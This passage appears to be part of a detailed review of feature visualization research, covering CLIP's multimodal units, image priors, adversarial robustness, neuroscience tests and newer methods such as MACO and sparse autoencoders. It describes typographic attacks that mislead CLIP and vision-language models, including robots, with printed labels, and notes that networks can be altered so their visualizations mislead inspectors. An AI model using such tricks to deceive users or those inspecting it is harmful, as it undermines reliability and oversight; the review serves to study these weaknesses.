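Here f maps the earlier activations to the chosen unit's activation, ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to those earlier activations, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product g ⊙ ∇f is the same linear estimate of each earlier channel's contribution that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used.

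Suppose two earlier channels have activations of 3 and 2, the face classifier gives them weights of 1 and 4, and the gradient is 1 for the first channel and 0 for the second. The added term is 1 × 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 × 0 = 3. Without the gradient it would be 3 + 8 = 11, with the 8 coming from a channel that has no effect on the unit. The optimizer could then draw a face that was irrelevant to the unit. Goh and colleagues judged by eye that including the gradient gave much better images.

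The theme is an image prior, so a face produced under the face theme is not evidence that the unit prefers faces to words. Differences between units under the same theme are more informative, because the choice of theme alone doesn't explain them. With the face theme, for example, emotion units produced smiling, crying or shocked faces. But for the published overview, the researchers picked whichever image, ordinary or faceted, best illustrated each unit. They also had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons they could not explain.

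### The apple labelled "iPod"

If a unit responds to both a thing and its written name, writing the name on something else should mislead the network. OpenAI's researchers taped a paper label reading "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP had classified the plain apple correctly, but it classified the labeled one as an iPod with near certainty, according to Shah. Gizmodo noted that CLIP was more confident in this answer than in its answer for the plain apple.

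Goh and colleagues measured how often such typographic attacks work by printing a word at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The linear classifier they tested, trained on CLIP's activations, labelled 74.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier's top answer became the intended class, and excluded photographs that already had that answer.

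| Printed text | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attack succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers found the words "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by studying units that responded to text. A finance unit, for example, responded to both piggy banks and "$$$". None of these words is the name of the intended class, so these attacks tested predictions based on associations the researchers had seen in the units. The researchers found other words, including "shark", by searching through class names, which requires no knowledge of the units. To confirm that the finance unit causes the piggy bank misclassifications, one could remove it and see whether the attack still works.

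Other researchers soon repeated and extended the test. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) reports that CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. Changing "Granny" to "Grannie" on a label was enough to make CLIP classify by the picture again. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort added handwritten labels naming the correct class to CIFAR-10 photographs. According to Shah, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%, but tiny changes to the pixels could still change its answer.

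Shah doubted that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. The image network may represent both an apple and a piece of paper with a word on it, while the test allows only one class name as an answer. A reader pointed him to experiments in which better-worded captions greatly reduced the errors, and he took them as support for his view. A zero-shot error therefore depends partly on which captions are provided. It can still be harmful, because a system that uses CLIP may require a single answer of this kind.

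Later work shows that words printed in an image remain easy to recover from CLIP-style networks. In *Dyslexify* (2025), a linear classifier applied to the final layer identified the word printed on a photograph with over 99% accuracy in every model tested. Written labels also still cause errors. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which examines the use of such labels to attack household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which written labels lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

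### Biased associations

The word tests and photographs also revealed associations that OpenAI considered harmful. It reported a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism, an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America, and a unit that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

Goh and colleagues checked whether the link between Islam and terrorism was limited to one unit. They printed words as images, recorded the activations of the whole layer, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. All the images show black text on white, which makes any two of them look alike, so without the subtraction "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98. After the subtraction, "Terrorist" still had a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that did not contain "terror".

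The researchers also examined which units the text network draws on for captions about feelings. For "pressured", it drew on a unit for Asian culture, and for "confident", on one for overweight people. To check such links, they used a blank image and raised the activation of the most important unit for each emotion they presented. The score for the emotion word rose, which shows that the units can influence a caption's score, but the test didn't measure how often they change the answer for a real photograph. The researchers treated such units as warning signs, not as proof of biased behaviour.

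### What "multimodal" means, and which units get a name

The word "multimodal" usually refers to different kinds of input, such as images and text. CLIP's image network receives only pixels, so it sees text as a picture of words. Goh and colleagues acknowledged this and regarded the link to the text network as a separate, less surprising form of multimodality, because CLIP is trained to produce that link. They avoided the term "concept neurons" because they thought it might encourage people to read too much into the neurons, which they compared to topics, or groups of loosely related words. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) applied the word "multimodal" to units inside a language model that respond to the content of images, and showed that altering these units can remove concepts from captions.

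Some units seem to depend on spelling as much as on meaning. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues suspected that the overlap began with the written words and then spread to pictures, though they could not rule out coincidence. They also found no case in which CLIP connected words in a non-Latin script to their meanings.

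The famous examples are hand-picked. Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man unit while looking through photographs that strongly activated units, and the team chose which units to display. The sample of 50 suggests that most units in the layer are interpretable to some degree, but not that most are as striking as the Spider-Man unit. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognize with a combination of units rather than a dedicated one.

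OpenAI's researchers also found no unit for San Francisco, although CLIP could often tell that their own photographs were taken there, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. The evidence did not break down into units for "California" and "city" either. The researchers suspected that the information was in a direction in activation space or some more complicated structure, which a search through pictures of single units would miss.

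## 2019 to 2026: Whether the images show the network or the image prior

Anyone who searches a network by looking at pictures of its units assumes that the pictures describe those units. But images computed for units in deep layers had seldom been recognizable without an image prior, and researchers disagree about what the prior does.

One side holds that the image prior only removes noise. *Feature Visualization* describes the high-frequency patterns in unconstrained images as a kind of cheating, "finding ways to activate neurons that don't occur in real life". On this view, the prior excludes inputs the network never receives, and the resulting image shows what the unit detects in photographs.

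Critics object that researchers adjusted the method until the images looked meaningful. Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred stronger penalties for deep layers because they made the pictures easier to interpret, and Nguyen and colleagues chose their generator by image quality. If researchers discard the settings that give unrecognizable images, the recognizable images that remain are poor evidence that the units have recognizable meanings. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, go further and argue that priors hide patterns the network uses.

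Both sides could be partly right. Much depends on whether the patterns that a prior removes ever matter when the network classifies a photograph.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after someone makes the most damaging small change to each image.

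Two hypothetical features, each a weighted sum of the pixels, show the difference. Changing the pixels by a vector of length 0.5 can lower such a sum by at most half the length of its weight vector.

| | Ear shape | Faint texture |
|---|---|---|
| Average of y · f(x) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.2 | 4 |
| Largest drop from a change of length 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Average after the worst change | 0.5 | −1.4 |

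The ear shape and the texture predict the label equally well, so ordinary training does not favor the ear shape. The texture is faint in photographs, so a network needs large weights to detect it, and the faintness also makes the texture easy to reverse.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and pick another class at random, such as "cat".
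2. Alter the photograph very slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat".
4. Train a new network on the altered photographs and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

The new network classified the unaltered photographs with good accuracy. The visible objects in its training set had almost no relation to the labels, so it must have learned from the faint patterns. These patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats, or they would not have helped the network classify them.

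This is good evidence that some patterns that look like noise to people matter in ordinary classification. But the noise in a computed image may not all be of this kind, because the experiment used tiny changes aimed at class labels, whereas activation maximization can alter an image without limit and often targets a hidden unit. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which do not exploit useful features.

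Researchers also dispute what the faint patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a prior that removes fine detail would hide less than Ilyas and colleagues suggest, because the larger object would still appear in the picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges their account more broadly.

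### Recognizable images with almost no prior

Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on patterns that a small change can reverse. It minimizes the average over the training images of

max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the network's error on image x with label y, and δ is a change no longer than ε. For each image, the program takes a few gradient steps to find a change that greatly raises the error, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the changed image.

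The permitted changes are small. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) sets ε to 3 for ImageNet. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, each between 0 and 1, a change of this size alters each number by about 0.008, or about 2 steps on the scale of 0 to 255.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained 50-layer ResNets with and without this procedure. They then computed images for units in the last hidden layer by gradient ascent from noise or randomly chosen photographs, with no penalty, random transformation or generator.

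For the ordinary network, the images strongly activated the units but looked meaningless, and often still resembled the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, each unit produced the same recognizable pattern from different starting images. These patterns also appeared in the test photographs that activated the units most. When Engstrom and colleagues stopped the ascent early, the result was an otherwise intact photograph with a single added feature, such as stripes.

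They also tested how much a photograph has to change before its activations in the last hidden layer match those of a second, unrelated photograph. In the ordinary network, the altered photograph could match closely while looking almost the same as before. In the robust network, a close match required a change much larger than ε, and the result resembled the second photograph.

Santurkar and colleagues used the same kind of network to generate pictures of whole classes. Each run started from a random image with the average colours, layout and pixel correlations of its class. This acted as a weak prior, so a green background in a picture of a frog might come from the starting image. The ascent could then change that image by a distance of up to 40, compared with the 3 allowed in training.

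The pictures looked realistic but did well on only one of two standard measures. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels images confidently and in varied ways. On ImageNet the pictures scored 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, then a leading image generator. On a measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explained the high Inception Score by noting that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which also raise the confidence of other networks. Even images from a robust network can therefore exaggerate the cues for a class.

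Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, using a different limit on the permitted changes, and then used it to turn images of zebras into horses. The results did not look like horses, and the classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. This failure supports the view that these images reflect what the network learned, because nobody trying to make attractive pictures would have chosen such a result.

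### What this implies for ordinary networks

These results show that recognizable images don't have to come from an image prior. Engstrom and colleagues compared networks with the same design, and only the ordinarily trained one produced the noise. Strides and pooling therefore can't fully explain the noise, which also depends on the trained weights.

But adversarial training changes which features a network learns, so a clear picture of stripes from a robust network is evidence about that network only. It doesn't show that an ordinary network has the same recognizable features hidden under its noise. Engstrom and colleagues themselves describe adversarial training as a prior on the learned features, which in effect moves the prior from the visualization to the training.

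Adding random shifts and rotations to the visualization of an ordinary VGG-16 improved the images, but they remained much harder to recognize than those from the robust network. This suggests that ordinary networks don't simply contain the same features as robust ones with noise on top, though the transformations may have been too weak to reveal those features.

Robust networks can also be less accurate. The ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used was only 45% accurate, well below AlexNet's 59%. However, *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that training against even smaller changes also gives interpretable features, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. The effect also occurs without adversarial training. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports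 it in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the image.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Suppose images have two pixels, and in every photograph the two are equal. One network computes the score 3x₁ + x₂ and another computes 2x₁ + 2x₂. On any photograph (t, t), both give 4t, so no test on photographs can distinguish them. Their gradients differ, however:

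(3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1).

Following (2, 2) keeps the two pixels equal if they start equal. The extra part, (1, −1), leads away from any image a camera would record. It also lengthens the first network's gradient, which makes that network easier to disturb, so adversarial training favours the second network.

Srinivas and colleagues measure the extra part as a share of the gradient's squared length, which here is 2/10, or 20%. They prove that, for very small random noise, this share equals the fraction of the network's response that comes from changes leading away from realistic images. In their experiments, networks that were more robust to such changes had more natural-looking gradients, but too much robustness harmed both the gradients and the accuracy.

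In this example the noise is irrelevant to photographs, as the first side claims. The noise in Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled training set does occur in photographs, though too faintly for people to notice. An ordinary network's gradient can include both kinds. A smoothness penalty applies to both, so it can remove patterns that matter along with irrelevant noise.

### Comparing computed images with photographs

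In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They then asked whether visualizations can also mislead in an unaltered network.

They tested images made for the class units of Inception V1 with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They reasoned that if such an image shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate largely the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Similar sanity checks already existed for saliency maps but not for feature visualization.

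For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for two inputs. They made three comparisons:

- Two photographs of the same class, which gives the most similarity one can reasonably expect.
- Two photographs of different classes, which gives the similarity of unrelated images.
- A photograph of a class and the computed image for that class.

They then rescaled the results so that the same-class baseline became 1 and the different-class baseline became 0. If the correlations in some layer were 0.40 for the same class, 0.30 for different classes and 0.31 for the computed image, the rescaled value would be (0.31 − 0.30)/(0.40 − 0.30) = 0.1.

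The similarity values were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where the computed image for "cat" was hardly more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of flowers or pizzas were. The values rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But the mismatch extends into layers that the Distill researchers had described as responding to parts of objects, where it is harder to justify. This mismatch is strong evidence against treating a class image as a typical example of how this network recognizes the class.

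The general conclusion that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images is broader than the test supports, because the test covered only one method and the last layer of one network. A class unit has the whole network beneath it, so an image can activate it through many combinations of earlier units. The curve detectors in module 3b have only a few layers beneath them, and their responses to drawn curves and their weights independently support the interpretation that they detect curves.

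The check also doesn't show why the computed images differ from photographs. The cause might be the prior or the search for an extreme activation. Repeating the check with several priors, and with an adversarially trained network, would help separate these causes.

A high score wouldn't settle the question either, because a method that returned a photograph of the right class would score very well without showing which part of the photograph mattered. Geirhos and colleagues likewise consider passing the check necessary but not sufficient.

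### Two curves with the same minimum and maximum

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a user can deduce about a unit from its optimal images alone. In their theory, a perfect visualization gives the user the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, along with the two activation values. The user must then predict the unit's activation for another input.

As a simple example of the problem, suppose the input x is a single number between 0 and 1, one unit computes x⁸, and another computes 1 − (1 − x)⁸.

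| Input x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁸ | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1 − (1 − x)⁸ | 0 | 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.99998 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical. At x = 0.5, one unit's activation is near 0 and the other's is near 1. A user who guesses an activation of 0.5 there will be wrong by nearly 0.5 for either unit.

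Always guessing that a unit's activation is halfway between its minimum and maximum guarantees an error of no more than half the range. The first theorem is that no way of interpreting the two optimal inputs guarantees a smaller error if the user knows only that the function is a neural network. For any unit, there is another with the same visualization on which the user's error is at least that large. The second theorem is that the user can't even reliably tell whether an activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum. Both results hold for trained networks, and for functions that only increase as their inputs increase.

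Even a weighted sum of two pixels can't always be identified from the inputs that minimize and maximize it. If each pixel lies between 0 and 1, then 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both reach their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1. With the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used, the two units would have different best inputs, which would distinguish them. This works only for linear units, not for deep ones.

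These worst-case guarantees establish that a misleading unit with the same optimal images always exists, but not how often training produces one. Researchers also rarely rely on just two images. A set of diverse images or photographs with moderate activations would distinguish the units in the table. Other researchers have run experiments on how well the images help people predict how real units behave.

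Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using the images to explore, but not to confirm, and always combining them with other methods such as dataset examples. The study of curve detectors worked roughly this way, using drawn curves to test hypotheses based on the computed images. The advice also partly answers the objection about adjusting the method. If a researcher changes the penalty until a face appears, the result is a hypothesis about the unit that must be tested with other evidence.

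### Showing computed images to animals

Neuroscientists can compute an image using a model of a cell and then test it on the real cell. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, describes the usual procedure. Researchers show an animal natural images, record from its visual cortex, and train a model based on a convolutional network to predict the responses. They then compute images that the model predicts will excite a chosen cell and show them to the animal. According to the review, the recorded responses match the predictions.

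Three teams published experiments of this kind in 2019. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo recorded from macaque monkeys' V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses such recordings, describes models built on AlexNet's activations and tested on three monkeys. Walker and colleagues studied the primary visual cortex of mice.

Ponce and colleagues did not use a model of the cell. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) describes the method, which combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm. A monkey views a set of generated images, the algorithm recombines and slightly changes the codes of those that excited the cell most, and the generator turns the new codes into the next set. Nguyen and colleagues had used the same kind of generator on network units. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream* notes that this kind of generator can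 also produce many images that don't resemble any object.

A strong recorded response shows that the image excites the cell, because a prior can make an image look natural but can't make a cell fire. The equivalent test on a network unit is trivial, because the image was computed from that unit. But a strong response doesn't show which part of the image mattered. For example, a cell that prefers a certain curve would still fire if the generator turned that curve into something like a face.

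Control images can help show whether an image reflects the network or the image prior. In mice, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compared computed variations of a cell's best image with random variations that changed the pixels less. The random ones evoked only about 55% as much activity, so the computed variations had preserved something specific that the cell responds to, beyond a general resemblance to the best image.

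Another useful control is to change the generator while keeping the same cell, as *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* did in macaques with two generators. If both generators produce the same shape for a cell, that shape is less likely to be a peculiarity of either one. The paper also warns that a single cell may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, so one optimal image can mislead in brains as well as networks.

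### Human brain regions

The 2025 study *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* extended the test to people. Shinkle and Lescroart used functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. They trained a linear model to predict brain responses to film clips from about 78,000 numbers per frame, taken from many layers of Inception v3. They computed images for five brain regions, using scaled Fourier coefficients and random transformations, and showed them to people in the scanner.

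For both people in the first test, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one region, the fusiform face area, for the other. The team then made images from four people's predicted responses and showed the images to four other people. In that test, three regions responded significantly more to the images made for them.

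All the images came from the same procedure, so the prior alone can't explain why different regions responded more strongly to different images. This is better evidence than a face-like picture by itself, though the samples are small and each region's response averages over very many cells.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) computed images for seven brain regions using TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain responses to video. The images for the face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. The area's predicted response was 0.339 to the best-scoring image, compared with 0.080 to a photograph of a face, 0.039 to a line drawing of a face and −0.020 to random noise.

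The computed image therefore produced a predicted response about four times as large as the photograph did. Bladon and Bent did not record from any brain, and they compared the image with only one photograph. They take this result to suggest that the optimizer found an exaggerated, partly adversarial stimulus rather than a typical face.

They avoided trained generators because a face in the output might come from the generator. They call their approach prior-free, but restricted the images to coarse grey patterns and added a penalty at the lowest strength that visibly suppressed fine textures. Allowing colour raised the predicted response only slightly, to 0.343, and covered the face with fine patterns. They chose the grey version because they considered its score a more faithful measure of the response to a face.

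The settings were the same for all seven regions, but only the face area gave recognizable faces, so the choice of region must explain much of the difference. However, Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five published face images with the clearest face their method had produced, even though it did not have the highest predicted response.

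## 2022 to 2026: New image generators, sparse features and written descriptions

Researchers designed most feature visualization methods for convolutional networks, but vision transformers have since replaced these networks in much of the field. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from all the others, not only its neighbours. The model often computes class scores from an extra summary token.

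In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues report that the 2017 method of scaled Fourier coefficients and random transformations fails on deeper networks, no matter how many transformations are added. Researchers have since built new image priors, replaced units with learned directions, and begun to describe units in words.

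### Fixing the amount of fine detail

Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. The 2017 recipe lets the optimizer change both. Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, sets every magnitude to its average over natural photographs, such as those in ImageNet, and optimizes only the phases φ:

φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))], where r is the average of |F(x)| over photographs x.

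Here F is the Fourier transform, a is the activation, and E is the average over random transformations τ, which crop the image and add noise.

Three rows of four pixels show what this rules out.

| Row of pixels | Magnitude at frequency 0 | At frequency 1 | At frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Shifted edges: 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Noise: 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

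With the magnitudes fixed at 2, 1.41 and 0, the optimizer can turn the first row into the second but not into the third. MACO therefore needs no penalty weight, and it halves the number of values to optimize. Fel and colleagues justify fixing the magnitudes with experiments in which people were more sensitive to changes in phase than to changes in magnitude.

MACO constrains the picture for every unit to have as much detail at each scale as an average photograph. A unit that responds to clear sky and one that responds to gravel get the same amount, so the overall smoothness of a MACO picture is not evidence about what the unit responds to. The constraint applies to the image as a whole, so the optimizer can concentrate fine detail wherever it raises the activation.

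Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 recipe and with direct optimization of pixels, and reported significantly better results for MACO. One of their three scores measures how closely a class picture resembles real images of that class. They left out methods with learned priors, because a method whose prior was trained on photographs would inevitably do well on it. The same caution applies to such scores for the methods that followed.

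### Matching the statistics of photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that MACO's pictures still repeated the same patterns many times on large networks. Their method collects reference photographs for the unit and looks for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as the references' activations, instead of maximizing an activation.

Suppose a channel has activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 at three positions in the computed image, and 3, 1 and 2 in a reference. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs them by rank, so the targets for the three positions are 1, 3 and 2. The optimizer reduces the squared differences from these targets. A pattern can appear anywhere in the image, but an image full of copies would have more high values than the reference.

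For a class unit, the references are random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most. If these patches all show beaks in front of grass, matching their statistics adds grass to the visualization, even if the unit responds only to beaks. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an attribution score, so that grass counts only if it contributed to the unit's activation.

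The VITAL paper describes tests on three convolutional networks (two older designs and the newer ConvNeXt) and two vision transformers. The measures included how accurately a classifier recognized the pictures, how far the pictures were from real photographs, and a user study. The paper reports that VITAL improved on the 2017 recipe, MACO and DeepInversion (an earlier method for picturing classes). VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a class picture, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

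Görgün and colleagues share the usual objection to image generators, but their use of reference photographs raises a similar question. A picture optimized to match the statistics of dog photographs will look like a dog partly because of that optimization, so its realism is weak evidence about the unit. The attribution scores are the part of the method most specific to the unit, and their quality limits what the picture can show about it.

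### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. It can play the part that trained generators played in 2016. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one to draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x)),

where p(x) is how likely the image x is as a natural image, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how strongly the activation counts. Of all distributions with a given average activation, this one differs least from natural images by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An invented example with three kinds of photograph shows the effect.

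| Kind of photograph | Activation | Share of all photographs | Share after weighting, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shape | 0 | 90% | 13% |
| Rounded leaf | 1 | 9% | 27% |
| Heart | 2 | 1% | 60% |

A search for the strongest dataset examples would return only hearts, but the weighted samples also include leaves, so the response is broader. Zhou and colleagues also argue that any fixed cutoff is fragile, because slightly moving the threshold can replace many of the examples and change the apparent meaning.

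Their sampler, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image at every denoising step and nudges the sample along the gradient of the activation. They tested it on 100 randomly chosen sparse features from DINOv3, a family of image networks trained without labels. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts, after tuning all three methods to produce similar activations.

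| Method | Average activation | Image quality, scored by software | Clarity of shared theme, human raters, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 2.92 |

The software score is higher for natural-looking images, which a diffusion model is trained to make. The four raters judged how clearly the pictures shared a theme, but even a clear theme can be wrong.

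Another of their experiments bears more directly on the role of the prior. They added a second objective, agreement with a fixed text prompt as measured by CLIP, and increased its strength. Across four images, the content changed greatly while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different images can evidently excite this feature about equally, so whatever guides the sampler helps determine which one a viewer sees. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that the network uses, a concern also raised by the 2019 experiments on faint patterns.

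Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, avoid optimizing each image. Their system, Vis-Lens, starts from CLIP's representation of a photograph and compresses it into a code. During training, the codes of photographs that strongly excite the target gather around one centre, and the codes of those that suppress it gather around another. To make a preferred image, one moves a photograph's code z towards a centre μ,

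z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z,

and a diffusion model draws the result. This assumes that CLIP represents whatever the target responds to. If a unit depends on a fine texture that CLIP ignores, Vis-Lens has no reliable way to draw it.

Zhao and colleagues tested Vis-Lens mostly on regions of the human brain, using a separate network to predict the responses. They compared it with BrainACTIV, which moves CLIP's representation along a single straight line. In the main test, which covered seven regions, Vis-Lens lowered the predicted response more than BrainACTIV in all seven, and its images were closer to real photographs. It raised the response more in three regions, equally in one and less in three. For artificial networks, they show preferred images for one unit in a convolutional network and one in a vision transformer. Vis-Lens beat BrainACTIV on both, but they found the concept behind the transformer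 unit ambiguous.

### Sparse features in place of units

A better prior doesn't help much if the unit has no single meaning. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that do. It takes a layer's activations e, computes a longer list of feature activations z, and rebuilds e from them:

z = σ(W₁e + b₁), ê = W₂z + b₂,

where σ is a function such as the ReLU. Training adjusts the weights to make ê close to e while keeping few entries of z active. Each column of W₂ is then a direction in activation space that belongs to one feature.

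Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) could be 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or 5 of the third alone. Training with a penalty on the sum of feature activations favours using the third alone, because 5 is less than 3 + 4. The first unit is part of both the first and third features, so the photographs that activate it most would show two different things, even though each feature could still have one meaning.

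The curve detectors of Inception V1 are a good test for sparse autoencoders because earlier work had established so much about them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found additional curve features that filled gaps left by the known units. No single unit represents these features, so pictures of individual units would not have revealed them. The result is more convincing than a list of new features alone, because the gaps had been noticed before anyone applied the autoencoder.

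*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends the approach to the parallel branches of the network's modules, but notes that work remains on the network as a whole and suggests automated descriptions. Sparse features have also been useful on specialized images. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, some channels responded to two cell structures, mitochondria and lysosomes, while sparse features picked out individual structures.

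The benefit seems to depend on the network. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) found the six units or sparse features that contributed most to a prediction and made one MACO picture for all six. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the pictures preserved what had driven the original prediction.

| Classifier | Type | Pictures from units | Pictures from sparse features |
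|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| ViT | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | Transformer | 0.08 | 0.89 |

Sparse features made the pictures much better for both transformers but somewhat worse for all three convolutional networks. However, the score measures the classifier's response, and the fooling images of 2014 also got a strong response even though people couldn't recognize them.

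In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) also edited the network. He trained an autoencoder on a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten classes. The picture he computed for a feature associated with golf balls showed round objects with a golf ball's texture. He then weakened or strengthened individual features by permanently scaling the weights of the final layer. Weakening the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero but hardly affected the other classes. Weakening a "tower" feature, shared by churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps, hurt recognition of the pumps but left churches largely unaffected.

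These edits are good evidence that the features matter to the decisions, but weaker evidence that the pictures show what the features represent. Flovik had identified the class features from their average activation on each class, so he knew which class to expect before he computed any image.

### Raw channels and sparse features in a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared pictures of raw channels with pictures of sparse features from the same layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model. The model works on a compressed version of the image, so they optimized that version and decoded it at the end. Because a feature can play different roles early and late in denoising, they made separate pictures for up to three steps at which the feature was most often among the strongest.

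Most pictures of raw channels showed no recognizable object. Channel 25 produced a mix of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and its dataset examples were dogs, cats and bears. Channel 1214 produced butterfly shapes at one step and noise at the others. Sparse feature 10331 produced a human figure at two of its three steps, and its dataset examples also contained people. Feature 9984 produced strokes running from top left to bottom right. Its dataset examples shared only a composition along the same diagonal, which would have been hard to spot from the examples alone.

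Szokalski and Modrzejewski made the comparison by eye and presented a few chosen cases rather than a score over all features. They also tuned the two versions separately, using a smoothness penalty and blurred gradients for the raw channels but neither for the sparse features.

The starting image is a larger concern. Without a suitable one, both versions collapsed into noise. This image came from running the diffusion model with the chosen channel or feature amplified, so the model under study also supplied the prior. For the diagonal feature, amplification alone produced grey-beige strokes, which may have carried over into the optimized image. For the human figure, amplification mostly produced plain grey-blue images. The human figure is the better example because it probably came from the optimization.

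They attribute the failed pictures of raw channels to adversarial maxima, noting that the activations were far above their normal range. Channel 25, for example, reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5. But the diagonal feature also reached 10.6, against a normal maximum of 3 to 4, so an extreme activation alone doesn't distinguish a misleading picture from a useful one.

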